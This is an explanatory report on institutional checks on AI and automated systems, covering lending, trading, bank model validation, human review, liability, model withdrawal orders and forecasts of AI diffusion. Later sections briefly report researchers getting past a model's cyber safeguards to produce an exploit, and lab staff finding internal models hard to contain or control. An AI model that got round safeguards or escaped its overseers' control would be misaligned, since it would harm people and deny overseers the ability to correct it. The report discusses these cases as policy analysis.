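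| Study | Comparison | Result for defaults or late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with a slider or without one | 13% larger reduction in late payments with the slider |
| Wang and colleagues | People and algorithm together, or either alone | Fewer good borrowers rejected, with no significant rise in risky approvals |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers' terms or the AI's | Too few defaults to tell |
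| *Rise of the Machines* | Algorithm or human underwriters | 6.8% lower default rate with the algorithm |

Lending overrides therefore seem most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, and less useful when the person is only reassessing the same data. Human discretion did not stop lenders from using the machine in any of these studies, although it did change who received credit and on what terms.

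### Why nobody approves each trade

Trading leaves much less time for human judgment. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares. Suppose it offers 1,000 shares at $10.00 and news raises their value to $10.05 each. If a person needs three seconds to approve a new price, a faster firm can buy all the shares at the old one, and the market maker loses $50. This can happen thousands of times a day. Trading firms therefore test a program in advance, limit how much it can lose, and let it send orders without human approval.

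Automated trading can go badly wrong. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. A joint report published that September by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs were rapidly trading the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a similar sale by the company, in which human traders also took part, had once taken more than five hours. The exchange that ran the futures market disputed how much of the crash this sale caused.

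An automatic mechanism at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves so that staff could assess the situation, and these pauses left fewer buyers. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. Human review may therefore have made this part of the crash worse, though firms that kept trading without it could have suffered large losses.

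Regulators responded mainly with more automatic checks. From June 2010, if the price of a share in one of the largest US companies moved 10% within five minutes, exchanges paused trading in it for five minutes. In 2013, exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 also requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders if they exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. A broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year, but nobody has to approve each order.

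Knight Capital, a large US market maker, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when its automated trading ran without effective limits. It began using new trading software that day, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that had already been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

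Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking the automatic controls that its 2010 rule required.

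Having people approve every order would have been impractical. Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, so if each review took five seconds, it would have needed some 7,400 reviewers working at once. A limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the program without anyone reviewing individual trades.

### How banks check their models

Banks also use models to set prices, estimate losses and decide how much capital they need. US supervisors expect a bank to examine such a model as a whole, not to approve each output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, sets out current good practice and replaced guidance from 2011.

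The central step is validation, which normally comes before a bank first uses a model. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank may need to adjust or replace it. Monitoring continues after approval, because a model that worked before may fail when economic conditions change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

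This resembles pre-approval in aviation, except that the bank does most of the checking itself. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. Until supervisors settle on an approach, banks must work out their own controls, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. That may slow a bank that fears later criticism, but it also leaves a bolder competitor free to adopt them first.

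### Dependence on a few suppliers

Validating each model separately can miss a problem that many firms share. The Federal Reserve tells banks to consider what happens when several of their models depend on the same data or assumptions, and to validate models they buy. But a supplier may keep its code and data secret, and a bank cannot easily see how many competitors use the same product.

Central banks and international regulators have begun to look at this wider problem. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that trading systems might amplify a shock by responding to it in similar ways. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published a report on monitoring AI adoption. The report highlighted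 financial firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud computing and AI models, and found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, three quarters of the financial firms that responded were already using AI. More than half of the uses they described involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Three suppliers accounted for 44% of the times firms named a model provider.

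Keeping a person in charge of each decision does not remove this shared risk. The South Korean savers kept much of their original portfolios, yet the AI's advice shifted their holdings in a common direction. If millions of savers consulted the same model, they could move a large amount of money towards the same investments even if they followed only part of its advice.

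## Which institutional checks stop AI outputs, and which are bypassed?

Bank supervisors examine a model as a whole because nobody can approve each trade. Other institutions review each output or act only after something has gone wrong, and many organisations also set rules for their own staff. The table compares these four kinds of check.

| Check | What triggers it | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
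|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval, including orders to stop | A developer wants to release a system, or an official learns of a danger | The whole system, for everyone | Faults that appear only in use, and other systems that can do the same thing |
| Human review | Each output | One wrong output | Errors the reviewer cannot see or has no time to look for |
| Liability after harm | Someone complains or sues | A repeat of the harm, and similar harms if companies fear paying | Harm that nobody notices or that is too small to sue over |
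| An organisation's own rules | A manager restricts or bans a tool | Open use on the employer's systems | Use on personal phones and accounts |

FDA clearance and aircraft certification are forms of pre-approval, while court sanctions on lawyers are a form of liability. An order to stop using a system also counts as pre-approval, because the system cannot return to use until an official approves it. Trading halts also stop a system, but they end automatically.

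### Two orders to stop

On 9 June 2026 the US AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend software against attack. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

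Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older and rival models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the ability that had alarmed the government was still available in other models after the order took Fable 5 away.

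Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations with government approval. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. To get Fable 5 back, the company added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

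The officials worried about what people might do with the model's correct answers, not about errors. The case shows how fast a government can stop a model, but it is weak evidence that distrust of AI outputs would lead to such an order.

Seeing a rival lose its best product overnight may also have made other companies more cautious, since it gave them a strong reason to cooperate with the government. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process in which the government could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at first. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework in early August without publishing it, and argues that the process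 is voluntary in name only.

California's order against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, was narrower. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

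Waymo had already had a chance to fix the problem. It stopped freeway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* That first pause lasted about two months, with freeway rides returning gradually from late July. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones despite the corrections.

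The new ban has no fixed length. Waymo must first show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and by 18 November the DMV had given no timeline. A robotaxi business can close before such an order is lifted. When the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, in October 2023, its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* noted that a suspension has no set time. Cruise never went back to carrying passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in 2024.

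Most of Waymo's service continued. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. That average does not show whether the cars were safe near road workers. It is probably weak evidence about freeway safety in general, because Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025 and the figures end in June 2026. The DMV's doubt was specific and supported by evidence. Still, some passengers may have switched to human drivers who were more likely to crash.

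### Green's case against human review

Human review is supposed to catch individual errors, unlike an order to stop, which applies to a whole system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that rely on such review. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, because they follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and often do no better when given an explanation of the system's output.

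Green argues that the policies can still do harm because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can point to the official who signs off each decision. If the algorithm makes a serious mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame that official. A review rule may therefore be worse than no rule if the agency would not otherwise have adopted the system. That condition is the weakest part of the argument, since some agencies would adopt the system without one.

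Green wants to put the burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that particular decision and show evidence that the planned kind of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human review. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Developers must build them so that the person in charge can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that this person be able to stay aware of it. The rules were originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical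 devices.

Making people aware of automation errors may not achieve much. In Skitka's flight experiments, teaching students about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but no less likely to miss problems the system failed to flag. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, but the pairs worked together, so two people who do not see each other's answers may catch more.

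*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human review in hiring and lending, two areas the EU AI Act covers. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with an AI system's advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

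The nature of the error may also explain this result. Suppose a system recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. Each rejection can look reasonable, because many good applicants of both sexes are rejected. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot detect this difference, though it is easy to find by comparing 1,000 decisions. Testing the whole system would work better here than reviewing its outputs one by one.

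Reviewers also miss errors that do show up in single cases, as people did in the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues. In medicine, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that one of their teams saw clinicians in 2025 fully trust predictions the team knew were wrong. The software displayed similar past patients to help users judge each prediction, but most people outside the development team ignored this feature. These are anecdotes, but the people reporting them had built the tool and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

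### What review is good for

Defenders of human review can reply that it does more than catch the machine's mistakes, because a reviewer may know something the machine does not. The lenders in Costello's experiment apparently did know such things about some of their customers. The Wisconsin judges who went against a risk score also seem to have been right on the whole.

Human review also limits how fast a bad system can do damage. Until 2016, staff at Australia's welfare agency checked about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year. The government then automated most of this work in a scheme known as Robodebt, and the agency began sending about 20,000 letters a week. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly income from their annual average, and so often produced debts that people did not owe. In 2019 a federal court declared one of these debts unlawful. Human reviewers might have accepted the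 same faulty estimates, but they would have processed far fewer cases.

People who think a decision is wrong need someone who can hear their case and change it. A reviewer who catches few errors unprompted may catch many more once the person affected points them out. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, which does not require an official to approve every output first.

The reply works for reviewers who have their own information, enough time and real authority, but not for an official who has only the file the machine used and two minutes to read it. Green's demand for evidence in advance would let agencies keep the first kind of review and drop the second.

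Organisations often have reasons to prefer the second. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a company whose doctors can either approve an AI's diagnosis quickly or make their own. A doctor who cares only about effort and liability makes an independent diagnosis if

*s* × *L* × (*h* − *q*) > *k*

Here *L* is the loss from an error, and *s* is the share of that loss the doctor must pay. *h* is the accuracy of a careful doctor, *q* is the accuracy of quick approval, and *k* is the extra effort of an independent diagnosis, expressed in money.

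In Xiao's main example, an error costs 2,000. Doctors are right 95% of the time when they make their own careful diagnosis and 90% of the time when they quickly approve the AI's output, but the extra effort costs them the equivalent of 60. A careful diagnosis saves an average of 100 per case in errors, so doctors make one only if they pay more than 60% of the cost of errors. The company does best by setting their share at 40%, so its doctors approve quickly. Quick approval also lets the company employ fewer doctors. With 50 patients an hour, it needs at least five if each case takes 5 minutes, but at least nine if each takes 10.

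A better AI makes it even harder to get doctors to review its output carefully. In Xiao's model, if quick approval were right 92% of the time, an independent diagnosis would prevent an average loss of only 60 per patient, the same value Xiao assigns to the extra effort. Even doctors who bore the full loss from every error would then have no reason to make one. The numbers are illustrative, and real doctors also care about their patients. Xiao also assumes that a careful doctor beats the AI, which is no longer true of many diagnostic tasks.

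### Who has to check a false summary?

Liability can also fall on the company that produces the output. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

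Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly". The judges rejected this argument because, as DW reports, they found that the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Unlike a list of links, they treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated the search results and put them into new words. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs.

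The judges also said that only Google could check the statements, at least by comparing them with the websites behind them, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*. Readers can sometimes make this comparison too, but it takes far more work in total. If 100,000 people read a false summary and each spent two minutes checking the links, that would take over 3,000 hours. Google could make the comparison once, before anyone reads the summary.

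The Munich court decided that Google could not rely on readers to doubt the false claims. It did not measure how many readers believed them. If Google had won, a company could have used the public's supposed distrust of AI as an excuse for publishing errors. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues showed that this distrust is also a poor safeguard.

So far, the ruling is only an interim injunction against particular claims, and AI Overviews remain available. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. Liability also depends on the victim discovering that the AI caused the harm. The publisher had good reason to notice a false accusation against it, but a reader who makes a bad investment after reading a wrong summary may never trace the loss to the AI. Even if the reader does, the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

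### Staff who use AI anyway

Organisations can act faster than courts or regulators by banning a tool or limiting what staff may do with it. But in the global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, almost half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting sensitive company information into public tools. Over half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own. Both figures include people who had done these things only rarely.

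A 2024 Microsoft report, cited in *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025), suggests why people keep quiet about using AI. Just over half of users were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and a similar share worried that doing so made them look replaceable. The report also found that 78% of the office workers who used AI brought their own tools to work, though many employers had no rule against this in 2024. Employers have since bought AI tools for their staff, which should reduce this kind of use but does not remove the fear of looking replaceable.

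A ban on AI can also weaken human review, because a manager who does not know that AI wrote a report will not look for the errors AI tends to make. As an invented example, suppose a firm's staff openly use AI for 1,000 documents a month, and 5% of these contain a serious AI error. Reviewers know which documents to check and catch 60% of the 50 errors, so 20 get through. If the firm then bans AI and staff secretly use it for half as many documents, nobody checks for AI errors and all 25 get through. A ban that cut use by 80% would reduce the number that get through to 10.

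### What makes a check hold

The cases suggest that a check is less likely to be bypassed when the system has a single point of entry, an accountable person has time to review it, its errors are visible, and no rival gains by skipping the check. The table applies these four conditions to each case. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters.

| Case | Single point of entry? | Accountable person with time? | Visible errors? | No rival who gains? | Result |
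|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June model withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes, after Amazon's report | No | The models went offline, but others could do the same task |
| Waymo freeway ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Freeway rides stopped and street rides continued |
| Review of hiring and lending advice | Yes | Often not | Rarely in a single case | No | Reviewers followed biased advice |
| German ruling on Google | Yes | Yes, at Google | Yes, to the publisher | Mostly | Google must stop the false claims, but may appeal |
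| Workplace bans | No | Rarely | Rarely | No | Many employees broke the rules |

A check works faster when all access to a model goes through one point. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that it was removing both models. It could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded, because each copy runs without the developer's help. But this kind of check is also imprecise. The order targeted foreign nationals, yet Americans lost access too. Employers can't cut off access to chatbots in the same way, because staff can open them on their phones.

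How much time people have to check depends partly on whom the delay hurts. Waymo loses the freeway rides while the DMV considers its evidence, so the officials have little reason to hurry. When a doctor in Xiao's model takes 10 minutes instead of 5, the doctor's own employer loses the extra time. The Commerce Department was in between, because its order also cut off US organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to defend their software, and some of them were the first to regain access.

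Visible errors trigger checks, but they can also make them too strict. A video of the Waymo car trying to pass the police spread widely, but nobody can film a crash that a driverless car avoided. Hidden errors can escape checks, so discrimination in hiring advice can continue for years if nobody compares the decisions.

Rivals can undermine a check even when the organisation subject to it complies. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that US limits on releasing models could give Chinese developers an advantage. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, and the US order had no effect on it. Competition can also undermine a ban within a firm, where an employee who obeys it may look slow next to a colleague who secretly ignores it.

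Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides outside California shows that companies do not always exploit gaps in the rules. A serious accident in Phoenix would probably have harmed it more than losing the rides, and would have made it harder to regain its California permit. The German ruling deals with rivals more directly, because its reasoning would apply to any search engine that writes its own summaries for German readers. If higher courts uphold it, a less careful competitor would face the same risk as Google.

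## How much should distrust change forecasts of AI takeoff?

California's freeway ban delayed one company's cars on one kind of road. A forecaster has to estimate the combined effect of thousands of such delays across an economy. The best-known argument that AI's effects will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

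### Why AI's effects might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, which is the development of new AI methods, innovation, which is the development of products that use those methods, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products among users. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, a code editor built on them is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

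Each process has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Productivity rose once factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because errors are harder to find in complex models. The Epic sepsis model, for example, took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could score well in tests on past records by flagging cases that doctors had already recognised.

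Early use can also be shallow. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and harms come mainly from using AI rather than developing it.

Little of this argument is about distrust. A factory owner who fully trusted the electricity company still had to rearrange the factory to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to keep consequential uses slow, but they don't expect human review of every output to last. They think reviewers will either start approving outputs without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors.

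### Do professionals already use AI widely?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that professionals were already using AI widely without waiting for their institutions. He wrote that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader pointed out in a comment on the AI Futures Project page that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models. If 40% of all doctors used them, for example, 76% of those users would be about 30% of the profession.

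In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Millions of people may have access to a new model on the day of its release, but its effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Many doctors who use AI use it only to transcribe their notes. About 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

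Their other example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after the first ones came out, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives this figure for free accounts and under 7% for paying users.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the guide also says that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Many people had apparently just never picked a thinking model from the menu. One design change can remove that barrier, so it will not hold AI back for decades.

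More recent evidence supports Alexander on how quickly people start using AI. By 2026, about four in five US doctors used it, and a similar share of software developers used it every day. In beSpacific's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, a pathologist reports having lost count of the generative AI products that administrators have introduced without FDA approval. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* calls it very plausible that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology.

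Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on how deeply people use AI. Few doctors use it to help with diagnosis, for example. Epoch AI also found that most users make little use of the most advanced systems, and that the share who make more use of them has probably been falling. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* put the average time ChatGPT users spent in the app at 17 minutes a day, only about 6% more than eight months earlier. Minutes in an app will become a poorer measure of how deeply people use AI, because a short session can produce a lot of work if an AI agent carries on alone afterwards.

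### Other causes of delay

Organisations hold back for several reasons, and distrust is only one of them. The table gives an example of each.

| Cause of delay | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A hospital pays for a scan-reading tool and still pays the radiologist | Cheaper tools or different payment rules |
| Integration | A factory owner must rearrange the building to benefit from electricity | Redesigned work, or AI that does the redesign |
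| Missing data | Staff know how a firm handles difficult customers, but nobody has written it down | Records, or AI that learns on the job |
| Protection of jobs | A profession insists that a member sign every decision | Bargaining or a change in the law |
| Warranted doubt | Nurses ignore a warning system whose alerts are mostly false | A more accurate system |
| Excessive distrust | A manager rejects a tool that did better than the staff in a fair test | Experience, or results from other firms |

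The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers were too "stodgy". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that most jobs require skills specific to one company, which AI systems had no reliable way to pick up. Managers who trusted AI completely would have run into the same problem. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so this problem is probably smaller now.

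One way to isolate excessive distrust is to imagine that everyone in an organisation learned a tool's true error rate overnight. Any delay that disappeared would have come from undeserved distrust. Any remaining delay would have some other cause, even if people described it as distrust. For instance, a professional body that wants to protect its members' jobs may cite safety concerns instead.

Delays can also overlap. Suppose a hospital needs three years to connect an AI tool to its records, and its doctors need two years to get over their excessive doubts. The doubts add no delay if both happen at once, but they add two years if the doctors refuse to let the work begin until they are convinced.

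### When review takes most of the time

Unnecessary checking costs more as the rest of the work gets faster. Take a project that needs 100 hours, of which 20 are human review. If AI does the other 80 hours of work 100 times faster, they take 0.8 hours. The project now takes 20.8 hours, so it is only 4.8 times as fast as before. In general,

speed-up = 100 ÷ (hours of review + 80 ÷ AI's speed)

where AI's speed is how many times faster than people it does the work. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law. The table shows how many times faster than the original 100 hours the project becomes.

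| AI's speed on the other 80 hours | With 20 hours of review | With 5 hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 | 17 |
| Instant | 5 | 20 |

Without AI, cutting review from 20 hours to 5 makes little difference. With AI that works 100 times faster, the same cut makes the project more than three times as fast. Organisations therefore have more incentive to cut review as AI gets faster, whether or not the review catches anything. Cutting those 15 hours loses more than it saves if they prevent expensive mistakes, but if they only reassure a nervous manager, the delay is due entirely to distrust.

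Kling (2026), in *AI links, 6/21/2026*, quotes a real example from Phil Le-Brun and Jana Werner. A financial firm's engineers used AI tools to modernise 100,000 lines of old code in a weekend, which saved three months of manual work. The firm's security board then insisted on a line-by-line audit that would take four months. If code written by people would have needed the same audit, AI made the whole project only about 1.7 times faster, cutting it from seven months to a little over four.

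The board may have had good reason to be careful with a financial system. But the engineers could also run the old and new programs on the same transactions and compare the results. This might find more errors than reading the code, and it would take far less time.

AI companies face the same problem. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

### A slower spread or a later start

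New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share of users = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*r* × (*t* − *m*)))

Here *t* is the year, *m* is the year in which half of people use the technology, and *r* sets how fast it spreads. The ratio of users to non-users is multiplied by e^*r* every year. This ratio is 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. Since ln 81 ≈ 4.4, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 ÷ *r* years.

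Distrust could halve *r*, or it could delay the start and leave *r* unchanged. The table compares the two for an invented technology.

| | 10% use it | 50% use it | 90% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distrust (*r* = 0.44) | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Spread at half the rate (*r* = 0.22) | 2028 | 2038 | 2048 |
| Start two years later (*r* = 0.44) | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |

A fixed delay moves every date by two years. Halving the rate barely shows at first but costs ten years by the end.

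Doubt that fades with experience works like a fixed delay. For example, the radiologists who used the lung-clot tool rejected far fewer of its positive results by the second year. If every hospital goes through a similar period after buying the tool, the benefits arrive a year or two late everywhere. Distrust lowers *r* if it also stops people from believing other users' good reports, because each new user then persuades fewer others. People who never change their minds lower the level at which the curve flattens out, an effect this simple version leaves out.

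Applying the formula to the American Medical Association's surveys shows roughly how far Alexander's evidence is from his opponents'. The share of doctors who use AI for anything went from 38% to 81% in about three years, which implies an *r* of about 0.65 and a rise from 10% to 90% in about 7 years. The share who use it to help with diagnosis went from 11% to 17% over the same period, which implies that the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 26 years. Both estimates are rough because they rest on very few surveys. Most of the increase in diagnostic use came after 2024, so the spread may be speeding up.

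### Does outside distrust reach AI research?

An AI company can use a model in its own research before outsiders decide whether to trust it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so accepting it requires some trust in AI outputs.

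METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. AP (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

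Under the review-time formula, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74) if the work that Claude now leads once took 26% of research time and now took none. Doubling research speed would require other gains too, such as AI help with the work that people still lead, or more staff and computing power.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that staff handed to the company's agents, grouped by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often the agents finished these tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the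 code that runs finished models for users.

A researcher can save time with an agent that usually fails, provided the result is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the person has to do the whole task after a failure. If checking takes half an hour, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, with the agent. If checking takes two hours, the average is about 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At this success rate, the agent saves time if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. At March's rate, the limit was about 41 minutes. A researcher who turned down an agent in March and accepts one now may simply be responding to the higher success rate.

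Researchers inside OpenAI vary in how much they use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest use costs up to $23,000 a day. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that most researchers used agents "sparingly and hesitantly". More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities. The hesitation may reflect distrust, unfamiliarity or sound judgement about which tasks are easy to check. Research has sped up despite it, and in August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

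Outsiders can still affect research through money and law. If customers doubted AI enough to stop paying, companies would have less to spend on computing power. Governments can act more directly. The June order against Anthropic's models applied even to the company's own foreign employees.

### Doubts among the people who build the models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

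These employees worry about what a model might do, which is different from doubting that its answers are correct. A very accurate model could worry them more than an inaccurate one. How much their worry should change a forecast depends on how the companies respond. If a company delays each new model's release by a year but lets its own researchers use it in the meantime, customers fall a year behind while research continues as before.

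A limit on training would slow the research too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes such a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

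Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so a company might make its models much more capable without crossing the limit. A company that waits could also lose ground to one that never made the promise.

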